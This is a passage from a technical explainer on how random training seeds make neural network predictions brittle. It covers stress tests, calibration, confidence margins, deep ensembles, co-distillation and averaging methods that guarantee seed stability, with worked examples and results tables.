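| Construction | Lowest | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Even the best networks were far from reliable on these sentences, so the seed determined how strongly each network relied on the shortcut, not whether it had mastered the grammar. On passive sentences, nearly every network followed the shortcut almost every time, so choosing another seed would hardly help. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the relatively successful networks and the failing ones lie in separate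 basins of the loss. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that the loss has many equally good minima and that the seed determines which one training reaches.

D'Amour and colleagues replicated the result with a larger version of BERT, pre-training five networks with different seeds and fine-tuning each one 20 times. Accuracy on sentences from familiar genres stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. The pre-training seed had a systematic effect too. A developer who downloads a single pre-trained network therefore cannot remove the influence of its pre-training seed by repeating only the fine-tuning.

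### Accuracy on the line

Other research seems to show that ordinary accuracy is a good guide to accuracy after a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. It plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data, on axes stretched near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

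The two sets of results are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models with very different ordinary accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with almost the same one. Suppose that accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection of models. Even if R² is 0.99, the models vary around the line with a standard deviation of one point, about four times the spread between Jordan's runs on sketches. Networks that differ only in their seeds have nearly equal ordinary accuracy, so the line predicts nearly the same shifted accuracy for all of them.

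A developer choosing between two methods can therefore expect the one with clearly higher ordinary accuracy to also do better on many kinds of shifted data. But ordinary scores are usually little help in choosing between several runs of the same method.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the new data. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained high when they averaged ten runs of each model, so the seed cannot be the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

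*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that learning a spurious feature can lower the loss on ordinary test data. That advantage disappears once the spurious feature varies independently of the core one, so a model that scores better on ordinary data can perform worse after a shift. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two vision-language models, with 11 billion and 7 billion weights, were trained on a growing share of images with misleading features. As that share grew, their accuracy rose on new kinds of misleading images but fell on images without misleading features.

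Neither of these papers varied the seed, so they do not show how much repeated runs of newer models would differ. The BiT results suggest that a larger network and more data do not remove the problem. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its runs varied more than ResNet-50's on images with changed contrast and on ObjectNet.

### What a stress test can settle

A stress test can show that a network fails to meet a stated requirement, such as working with a new camera. If developers test networks trained from several seeds, they can also see whether choosing another run would help. Some BERT networks did much better than others on the swapped sentences, so a developer could select one of those, but would probably need different training data or a different design to do better on the passives.

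A few training runs may not be enough to find the problem. If one seed in ten produces a network that fails on the new camera, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will produce such a network, and a 35% chance that none of ten will. A stress test result also applies only to the network tested, so the developer has to repeat the test after every retraining.

A network's accuracy on one stress test is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on others. Among the 100 larger BERT networks, the correlation between accuracy on HANS and on other language stress tests was at most about 0.2. Jordan found that accuracy on sketches explained only 0.1% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, so a developer who picks the best run on sketches can expect about average performance on ObjectNet.

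The harder problem is that someone has to think of each test. D'Amour and colleagues altered the times of blood tests because critics had already asked whether the kidney model relied on hospital routine. Heljakka and colleagues object that underspecification concerns behaviour in conditions nobody has observed, so a developer who fixes the observed failures may still have missed others. Stress tests are still useful for known risks, but passing them cannot establish that a procedure is fully specified.

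Developers could also look for misleading features inside the network, without first guessing which inputs would reveal them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that this remains difficult. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's internal activity into features, have shown promise when the misleading feature is simple, but they often fail on shifted data.

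## Does a network's confidence score reveal which predictions are brittle?

Training a second network takes as much computation as training the first, so developers would like to find brittle predictions with the network they already have. They could use its confidence score, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A photograph that gets 0.99 for "wolf" is less likely to change class in another run than one with a near-tie between two classes. But even a high score doesn't guarantee that every run would agree, because it is computed from one network without reference to any other.

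### How outputs become probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number zₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between outputs matter, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities.

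A network's confidence score depends on the input and on one set of weights, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of training runs would predict the same class. All runs might give that class about 0.67, which would make the prediction stable. But half the runs might instead give 0.67 to one other class, which would make self-consistency 0.5. A user who sees only one network's score can't tell these cases apart.

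### What calibration means

A network is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use the following condition for every confidence level c:

P(predicted class is correct | confidence = c) = c

This concerns the scores of a single network, unlike the calibration across runs described earlier. To measure departures from this condition, researchers sort the test cases into bins B₁ to Bₘ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

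ECE = Σ (|Bⱼ|/n) · |acc(Bⱼ) − conf(Bⱼ)|

Here |Bⱼ| is the number of cases in a bin, n is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 cases, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%, and a second bin holds the other 400, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 72%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

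A low ECE can hide larger calibration errors. If scores are ten points too high for half the cases in a bin and ten points too low for the rest, the errors cancel and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, who found that binning tends to make ECE understate the true miscalibration.

### Temperature scaling and current classifiers

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling. The developer divides all outputs by one positive number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence scores and a T below 1 raises them. With T = 2, the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled cases, without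 changing the weights. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibration fitted in this way on a validation set also holds on test data of the same kind.

Neural networks are no longer typically overconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared older and newer image networks on ImageNet and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, a newer design, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. The Vision Transformer, an older design, was less accurate at 81.8% but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038 before scaling and 0.021 after. CLIP and SigLIP, which classify images by comparing them with text, are an extreme case of underconfidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that their raw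 scores give nearly uniform probabilities.

The correction is less dependable on other kinds of data. When Hekler and colleagues fitted it on ordinary photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, it increased the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. On medical images, recalibration helped about as much for skin lesions as for ordinary photographs, but less for breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest x-rays.

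Even perfect temperature scaling would not make any prediction less brittle. Dividing all outputs by the same number preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Churn between two networks therefore doesn't change, even if each network has its own temperature. With two classes, scaling also keeps the cases in the same order from least to most confident, so a hospital that sends the least confident tenth of its x-rays to a second doctor would pick the same x-rays before and after scaling.

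### Two calibrated networks that contradict each other

For a hypothetical disease, two independent yes-or-no findings divide patients into four equal groups. Network A uses only the first finding and network B only the second.

| Findings present | Patients with the disease | Probability from A | Probability from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| First only | 50% | 70% | 30% |
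| Second only | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Neither | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Network A assigns a 70% probability of disease to everyone with the first finding. The disease rate is 90% in half of these patients and 50% in the other half, so 70% of them are ill. A assigns 30% to everyone without the first finding, and 30% of those patients are ill. Network A is therefore perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate, and so is B.

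Yet the two networks make opposite predictions for every patient with exactly one finding, which is half of all patients. For a patient with only the first finding, A predicts disease and B predicts health, each with 70% confidence, although the true disease rate in that group is 50%. Both networks report 70% confidence for every patient, so the scores don't show which half of the predictions would change if the hospital switched networks.

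Both probabilities are correct for the groups they describe. The patient has the first finding, and 70% of patients with it are ill. The patient lacks the second finding, and 70% of patients without it are healthy. A calibrated network is right about a share c of all the cases to which it gives confidence c, but that share need not hold in any smaller group within them, and another calibrated network need not put the same patient in a similar group. In the example, both networks have an ECE of zero even though every probability they give is 20 points away from the rate among patients who match on both findings.

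Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that if equally accurate models disagree strongly about a person, those models cannot make a reliable prediction for that person. That is true of the patients here with one of the two findings, because nobody could do better than a coin flip for them using only those findings.

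Real training would probably not stop at network A or B. A network that used both findings would also be 70% accurate, but its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.51 instead of 0.61, so gradient descent would tend to move toward it. The example shows that calibrated networks can behave like A and B, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Comparing two such networks can also help to correct both. Reconcile, an algorithm by Roth and colleagues, looks for groups of cases where two models' predictions differ substantially and uses labelled data to correct them. Labels for the patients with one finding would show that both networks are 20 points off. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested the algorithm on pairs of models and found that their predictions quickly became almost identical. But the developer needs the second model to find where the first needs correcting.

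### How calibration limits confident contradictions

When two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. A calibrated network is wrong on at most a share 1 − c of the cases where its confidence is at least c. Two calibrated networks can therefore contradict each other, both with confidence of at least c, on at most 2(1 − c) of all cases. This limit is 60% of cases at 70% confidence, 10% at 95%, and 2% at 99%.

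A user with one network gets less protection than these figures suggest. They apply only if both networks are calibrated and confident. If the first network predicts a class with 99% confidence and the second favours another class with 55%, the prediction still changes, but the limit doesn't cover such changes. The figures are also shares of all cases, so the contradictions could fall mostly in one small group of patients.

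### The margin between the top two classes

Direct evidence also links confidence to churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues define a margin γ, the difference between the largest and second-largest probabilities. They measure the distance D between two runs' lists of probabilities by summing the absolute differences over all classes, and prove that the runs can disagree about a case only if D exceeds the smaller of their two margins.

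When two runs predict different classes, D must be at least γ₁ + γ₂, which is a slightly stronger bound. Suppose the first run predicts "wolf" and the second "husky". "Wolf" leads "husky" by at least γ₁ in the first run and trails it by at least γ₂ in the second, so the two probabilities must change by at least γ₁ + γ₂ in total. If two runs swap probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, both margins are 0.05 and D is 0.10, exactly the minimum. If the first run has a margin of 0.9, a second run can predict another class only if D is at least 0.9.

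If runs usually differ by similar amounts, predictions with small margins should change most often. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2023), who found that predictions from models with near-equal performance vary most near decision boundaries, where the leading classes are almost tied.

A developer with only one network can compute γ but not D, which depends on the other run. In the four-group example, the margin is 0.4 for every patient, but D is zero for half of them and 0.8 for the rest.

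Raising a network's margins does not necessarily help either. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried this by penalizing entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The table compares ordinary training with the penalized version that had the lowest churn.

| | Churn, ordinary | Churn, with penalty | ECE, ordinary | ECE, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
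| CIFAR-10 | 5.72% | 5.59% | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.77% | 26.55% | 0.152 | 0.174 |
| ImageNet | 15.22% | 14.92% | 0.037 | 0.062 |

On ImageNet, calibration became much worse while churn fell by only 0.3 points. Some of that drop may reflect fewer errors, since accuracy rose by 0.39 points. On CIFAR-10, the improvement in churn is smaller than the variation between pairs of runs. Churn probably falls so little because the penalty increases D along with the margins. Temperature scaling with a T below 1 shows this most clearly, because it raises every margin without changing any predictions.

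### High confidence far from the training data

The margin is least informative for inputs far from the training data, where no data has pushed two runs to agree. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

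The proof has three steps:

- ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant.
- If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there.
- From then on, every output grows or shrinks in proportion to α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between them keeps widening, and softmax turns a wide gap into a probability close to one.

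For example, suppose the outputs for two classes in the last region are α and 0. The first class gets a probability of 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, since with T = 2 an input twice as far away gets the same score.

Hein and colleagues did not study churn, but their theorem applies to each of two training runs separately and does not guarantee that both runs favour the same class. In logistic regression, for example, if a feature is zero in every training case, its weight can keep its random starting value, as described earlier. The model would then give near-100% confidence to a new case with a large value of that feature, and the seed would determine which class it predicted.

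The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum, but features such as income or a laboratory value may have no such limit. High confidence far from the training data can be avoided. Hein and colleagues also consider networks whose outputs are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training cases. Far from all the cases, every output is close to zero, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities. For ordinary image networks, they added noise images to the training data and penalized high confidence on these images and slightly altered versions of them. This lowered confidence on noise and unrelated photographs, with similar test error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to receive the probability far from the training data.

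### Testing confidence against retraining

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) tested whether low confidence identifies the predictions that change. They trained a small network ten times on each of nine two-class chemistry datasets, which had 304 to 4,658 training molecules. Two of these networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules, depending on the dataset.

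They then ranked the test molecules by the entropy of a single network's probabilities, which with two classes is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest confidence. The first tenth of the ranking contained 21% to 47% of all disagreements, compared with 10% for a random ranking. Combining these shares with the overall churn gives the following figures for four of the datasets.

| Property predicted | Churn, all molecules | Churn, least confident tenth | Churn, other nine tenths |
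| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 8.0% | 37% | 4.8% |
| Causing mutations | 15.2% | 42% | 12% |
| Blocking the enzyme BACE | 16.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Heat stability of porous materials | 21.8% | 46% | 19% |

The least confident tenth of predictions changed far more often than the rest, so confidence helps identify brittle ones. But most of the disagreements were among the other nine tenths. That group includes moderately confident predictions as well as very confident ones, so its churn is probably higher than that of predictions with 99% confidence, for example.

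Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. Ten networks disagree most when they split five to five on a molecule, and even then only 25 of the 45 pairs, or 56%, disagree. On the dataset with an overall churn of 15.2%, even a perfect ranking could therefore place no more than about 37% of the disagreements in its first tenth. The entropy ranking placed 28% there. Across all nine datasets, it found between about two thirds and nine tenths of the maximum possible.

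These results do not isolate the effect of the seed, because Prastalo and Jablonka trained each network on a new random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, which leaves out about 37% of the molecules on average. Many predictions may have changed because the data differed. The networks were also much smaller than typical image classifiers, so confidence might be better or worse at identifying predictions that are brittle in the sense used here.

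A single network can also provide another signal, which is whether its prediction changes when the input is slightly altered. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared this signal with confidence on natural and medical images. On average, the signal was worse than confidence at detecting errors in every family of networks tested, and many wrong predictions on retinal images did not change when the images were altered. The comparison concerns errors, though, and a prediction can be wrong without being brittle.

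Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025) trained 50 networks on medical images for each combination of dataset and design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. At least one network disagreed with the others on 1.2% of cases for one combination and on 50% for another. On other cases, all 50 gave the same wrong answer. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that detecting arbitrary predictions requires more than one model. The chemistry results suggest that a single network's confidence scores can help identify which predictions to check first, but a high score does not establish that another training run would give the same prediction.

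Prastalo and Jablonka recommend one extra training run, and report that ranking molecules by observed churn beats entropy on all nine datasets. The advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Their churn ranking came within four points of the highest possible result on seven datasets, which suggests that they used the same runs to rank the molecules and to count the disagreements. By reviewing the top 30% of molecules, they found 48% to 83% of the disagreements with one extra run and 58% to 100% with all ten runs. One extra run can miss disagreements because, even when the runs are evenly split on a molecule, a second network agrees with the first half the time.

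## What does training several networks reveal, and what does it cost?

A developer who trains a second network can see whether it agrees with the first about a case, but still has to choose an answer when they disagree. An ensemble provides one by combining the outputs of several networks trained with different seeds. Its answer is usually more accurate than a single network's and changes less when the developer repeats the whole procedure. The separate outputs also show which cases the networks disagree about.

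### How a deep ensemble works

Ensembles are much older than deep learning. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to measure the uncertainty of neural networks. Their recipe has three steps:

- Choose a loss that is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Cross-entropy has this property. If 70% of patients with certain findings are ill, the average loss for these patients is lowest at an output of 0.7.
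- Train M networks independently on all the training data, each with its own starting weights and its own order of examples. The recommended default is M = 5.
- For a new case x, average the networks' probabilities for each class y: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y|x).

Older ensemble methods often use bagging, which trains each model on a random sample drawn with replacement, as in the chemistry experiments described earlier. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, probably because each network then learns from fewer distinct records. Using different seeds was enough to vary the networks.

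On ImageNet, adding networks had the following effect.

| Networks | Error rate | Average cross-entropy loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks achieved almost nine tenths of the reduction in errors that ten did.

Averaging the networks' predicted probabilities is guaranteed to give a loss no higher than the networks' average loss, because −ln p is a convex function. For example, if five networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.10 to the correct class, their average loss is 0.85, while the loss of their average probability, 0.60, is 0.51. The ensemble can still have a higher loss than its best member, and the guarantee does not extend to accuracy.

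### What the average hides

If the outputs of five networks average 0.60, a user who sees only that average can't tell whether each network gave an uncertain 0.60 or whether three strongly favoured one class and two the other.

Entropy, defined earlier, separates these cases. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 bits when one class has all the probability to 1 bit when both have half. The entropy of the averaged probability splits into two parts:

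entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement

| Outputs | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.97 bits | 0.51 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |

Researchers often interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself (a blurry photograph, for example), and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) advise caution about this interpretation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* If disagreement measured a separate kind of uncertainty, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones even when the networks' average uncertainty is the same. They compared CIFAR-10 with similar images from other sources and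 found almost no such difference.

This objection matters less for brittleness. If three of five networks predict yes and two predict no, the prediction depends on the seed, whatever the reason. But five networks give only a rough estimate of how brittle the prediction is. If 20% of all training runs would produce a network that rejects a loan application, five randomly chosen networks will all approve it 33% of the time.

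Networks can also agree and be wrong. In the earlier example with two medical findings, networks A and B agree about patients with both findings, but the probability they give is 20 points too low. For patients with only one finding, A and B disagree, and the average of their probabilities is exactly right. Averaging therefore corrects errors that differ between the networks but not errors they share. On ImageNet, most errors remained even with ten networks.

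### Approximations around a single solution

Training five networks is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get varied predictions from one training run. Many of these approximate a Bayesian calculation. In Bayesian statistics, every possible setting of the weights w has a probability given the training data:

P(w | data) ∝ P(w) · Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here P(w) is the probability assigned to w before seeing the data, and the product measures how well w predicts the training labels. The ideal prediction averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by P(w | data). Nobody can compute this exactly for a network with millions of weights. Three common shortcuts start from one trained network:

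- Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout switched on at prediction time. Each pass switches off a different random part of the network, and the developer averages the outputs of many passes.
- The Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. The developer draws sets of weights from it.
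- Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from the last part of a training run, which gives one network. A variant fits a bell curve to these late weights and draws several networks from it.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports a test of whether such methods produce predictions as varied as those of separate training runs. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and applied them to photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement among five networks from each method, using the entropy-based formula above. Disagreement was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for steps in random directions from one solution, and 0.087 and 0.034 for two kinds of bell curve fitted to weights from late in training.

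Sampling networks further from a single solution makes them disagree more but also makes them less accurate. At any given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than networks sampled around one solution or by dropout. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues did not test the Laplace approximation, but it probably has the same limitation because it also samples around one solution.

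*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes the separate solutions as divided by barriers of high loss. These barriers lie on the straight line between two solutions. Fort and colleagues also connected two solutions by a curved path of low loss and found that the predictions still changed along it. A method that explores only low-loss weights near its starting point can therefore miss very different predictions elsewhere.

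Another method repeatedly raises and lowers the step size during a single run to try to reach several solutions. Fort and colleagues found that it produced quite varied networks, though significantly less varied than separate runs. All these methods can underestimate how brittle a prediction is, because they may show little disagreement on a case where a new seed would change the answer.

### Ensembles on shifted data

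*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the most extensive comparison on shifted data. It compares ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, dropout and several Bayesian approximations. The tasks include classifying photographs, sorting newsgroup posts by topic and predicting clicks on advertisements. It applies 16 kinds of distortion to the photographs, each at five strengths.

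Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles stayed the most accurate, and under strong distortion they also had the lowest calibration error. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted photographs but much less well on strongly distorted ones. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities than no correction. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better than smaller ones, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

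Other methods did better than ensembles in some tests. On handwritten digits, variational inference, which learns a bell curve for each weight during training, was the best method under shift but the least accurate on ordinary digits. Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. On the advertising data, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once the researchers had replaced more than 60% of the categorical values with random ones.

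These results concern the quality of the probabilities, not churn, and come from networks that are now old. The 2026 review still gives five networks as the common choice and reports diminishing returns beyond that, but it bases this on the work of Fort and colleagues. Ensembling might improve calibration less for newer networks. An ensemble's confidence in its predicted class can't exceed the average of its members' confidence scores, so averaging tends to lower confidence. That helped when networks were overconfident, but it could worsen calibration for the newer, underconfident image networks until the developer corrects it.

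### One larger network instead of five

A developer could use the same computation to train one larger network instead of several. Abe and colleagues compared four networks of the ResNet-18 design with a single wider network that had nearly the same performance on CIFAR-10. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, largely on the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

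Abe and colleagues also checked whether ensembles do better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy would predict, given the straight-line relationship described earlier. Ensembles lay on the same line as single networks, even when they combined networks of different designs. The results for loss and calibration were similar. Abe and colleagues conclude that they found no reason, apart from practical ones, to prefer an ensemble to a suitable single network.

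Ovadia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion. The two results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network that already matched it on ordinary data. They acknowledge that training a single network to do this is not always easy, and doubling the filters may not be enough. An ensemble can also outperform a single network with the same number of weights. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that splitting one wide network into several independent thinner ones improves performance if the memory budget is large enough.

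The objection covers accuracy, loss and calibration, but the user of a larger network still sees only one output per case and cannot tell whether another run would have given a different answer. A larger network may have fewer brittle predictions because it makes fewer errors, but runs of BiT, the larger network in the stress tests, still disagreed about some ordinary photographs. To find such cases, a developer has to train the larger network more than once too.

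### How far voting steadies an answer

An ensemble is also the product of random training. If the developer trained five new networks with new seeds, the combined answer could change. The effect is easiest to calculate for a majority vote between two classes. If a share p of all runs says yes, the probability that at least three of five networks say yes is

q = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Two such ensembles disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), just as two single runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

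| Runs that say yes | Two single runs disagree | Two five-network votes disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 32% | 11% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48% |

Voting makes the answer much steadier when most runs already agree, but hardly helps when they are almost evenly split. Each ensemble would need about 245 networks to lower the disagreement in the second row to 11%. Averaging probabilities gives slightly different figures, because a network with a probability of 0.95 counts for more than one with 0.55. Close cases remain difficult with this method too.

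Voting also strengthens the majority's answer whether or not it is right. If 80% of runs classify a case correctly, a majority vote of five runs is correct 94% of the time. If only 20% do, the vote is correct 6% of the time. Ensembles are more accurate overall because cases that most runs get right are more common than cases that most runs get wrong.

### Training two networks to agree

An ensemble has to run all its networks for every prediction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead developed a version of co-distillation, which trains two networks together and keeps only one of them. The loss for the pair is

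L(w₁) + L(w₂) + β · (average distance between their probabilities)

where L is the ordinary loss and β sets the strength of the penalty for disagreeing. The distance for each training example is the sum of KL(p₁‖p₂) and KL(p₂‖p₁), where KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ). It is zero when both networks give the same probabilities. The penalty starts small and grows during training.

The penalty only makes the two networks in one pair agree, so low churn between them would prove little. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with new seeds and compared the networks they kept from separate pairs. They also tested distillation, which trains an ensemble and then trains one new network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities.

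| Method | Training cost | Churn, CIFAR-10 | Churn, CIFAR-100 | Churn, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.72% | 26.77% | 15.22% |
| Distillation from two networks | 3× | 4.47% | 18.86% | 12.92% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 4.29% | 17.70% | 11.45% |
| Co-distillation with entropy penalty | 2× | 4.21% | 17.09% | 11.05% |

Co-distillation reduced churn by between a quarter and a third, and took less computation than distillation. Accuracy rose from 76.00% to 76.74% on ImageNet and from 73.26% to 76.58% on CIFAR-100, and calibration improved on both datasets. Adding the entropy penalty, which did little alone, reduced churn a little further but made calibration on ImageNet worse than with co-distillation alone.

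Fewer errors explain only a small part of the drop in churn on ImageNet, because the error rate fell by 3% of its original value and churn by 25%. Churn also fell because co-distilled networks from separate runs make the same mistakes more often. Two such networks give the same wrong class to about 16% of the ImageNet photographs, up from 13% without co-distillation. On CIFAR-100, the share rises from about 8% to 13%. Although co-distilled networks make fewer errors in total, a developer who compared two of them would therefore miss more errors than with ordinary networks.

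### Averaging to a stated seed stability

Neither an ensemble of five nor co-distillation comes with a promise about how much a prediction can change. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, offer one for models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They call a training procedure (ε, δ)-stable on fixed training data if, for every test case x and two random seeds s and s′,

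P(|f_s(x) − f_s′(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ δ

With ε = δ = 0.1, for example, two runs may differ by 0.1 or more at most 10% of the time.

To reach a chosen level of stability, they use subbagging. The developer draws V random subsets of the training records, each containing a fixed share of them, trains a model on each subset with a new seed, and averages the V predictions. The result is (ε, δ)-stable on k test cases if

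V ≥ (ln(2k/δ)/ε²) · (4v² + 2ε/3)

where v² is the largest variance of a single model's prediction across subsets and seeds for any of the test cases. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, so the developer can calculate a sufficient V without knowing anything about the model. For one test case and ε = δ = 0.1, the worst case requires 320 models. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, 32 are enough. Covering 10,000 test cases raises the worst-case number only to about 1,300, because it grows with the logarithm of k. Reducing ε to 0.01 for a single test case raises the worst-case number to about 30,000.

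Williams and Schuler tested this with a small neural network on 100 simulated records, using 1,000 seeds and one test case. Without subbagging, predictions differed by more than 0.1 in 75% of pairs of runs, but with subbagging over 320 models, no pair differed by that much. Such a small experiment is little evidence about large networks, but the guarantee rests on the proof. The experiment also suggests that fewer models would have been enough.

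The method trains each neural network on only part of the data (two thirds in this test), which is a drawback, since bagging made Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles less accurate. But the proof only requires the V predictions to be independent draws from one procedure, so the method should also work for networks trained on all the data with different seeds, with v² as the variance across seeds.

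The guarantee applies to the score, not the class. If a lender approves applications that score above 0.5, a change from 0.52 to 0.48 is well within ε = 0.1 but turns an approval into a rejection. Applicants near the threshold can still have brittle predictions.

Williams and Schuler mainly want to prevent a different problem, in which a statistician who analyses a drug trial with machine learning finds no effect, sets a new seed and finds a significant one. They propose adding models to such an analysis until the estimated variation between seeds falls below a chosen limit. In a simulation, this took about 20 seconds and came very close to the required stability. Averaging the final estimates over 80 seeds either failed to reach it or took about ten minutes, depending on how the analysis split the data.

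### Whether a steadier answer is better supported

A large enough ensemble gives almost the same answer every time it is retrained, even on a case that divides the individual networks, but the extra networks add no evidence about the case. Suppose 55% of training runs produce a network that approves a particular loan application. Two ensembles of 1,001 networks, each deciding by majority vote, would disagree only about 0.15% of the time. The applicant would almost certainly be approved again after retraining, even though about 45% of the networks would still vote to reject the application.

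Choosing the majority's answer is still more defensible than deploying one random network, because it does not depend on which seed came first and is right more often overall. But a developer who publishes only that answer hides the split among the networks. Publishing the vote share too would show that the approval was narrow, and would let the developer withhold an answer when the networks disagree too much.

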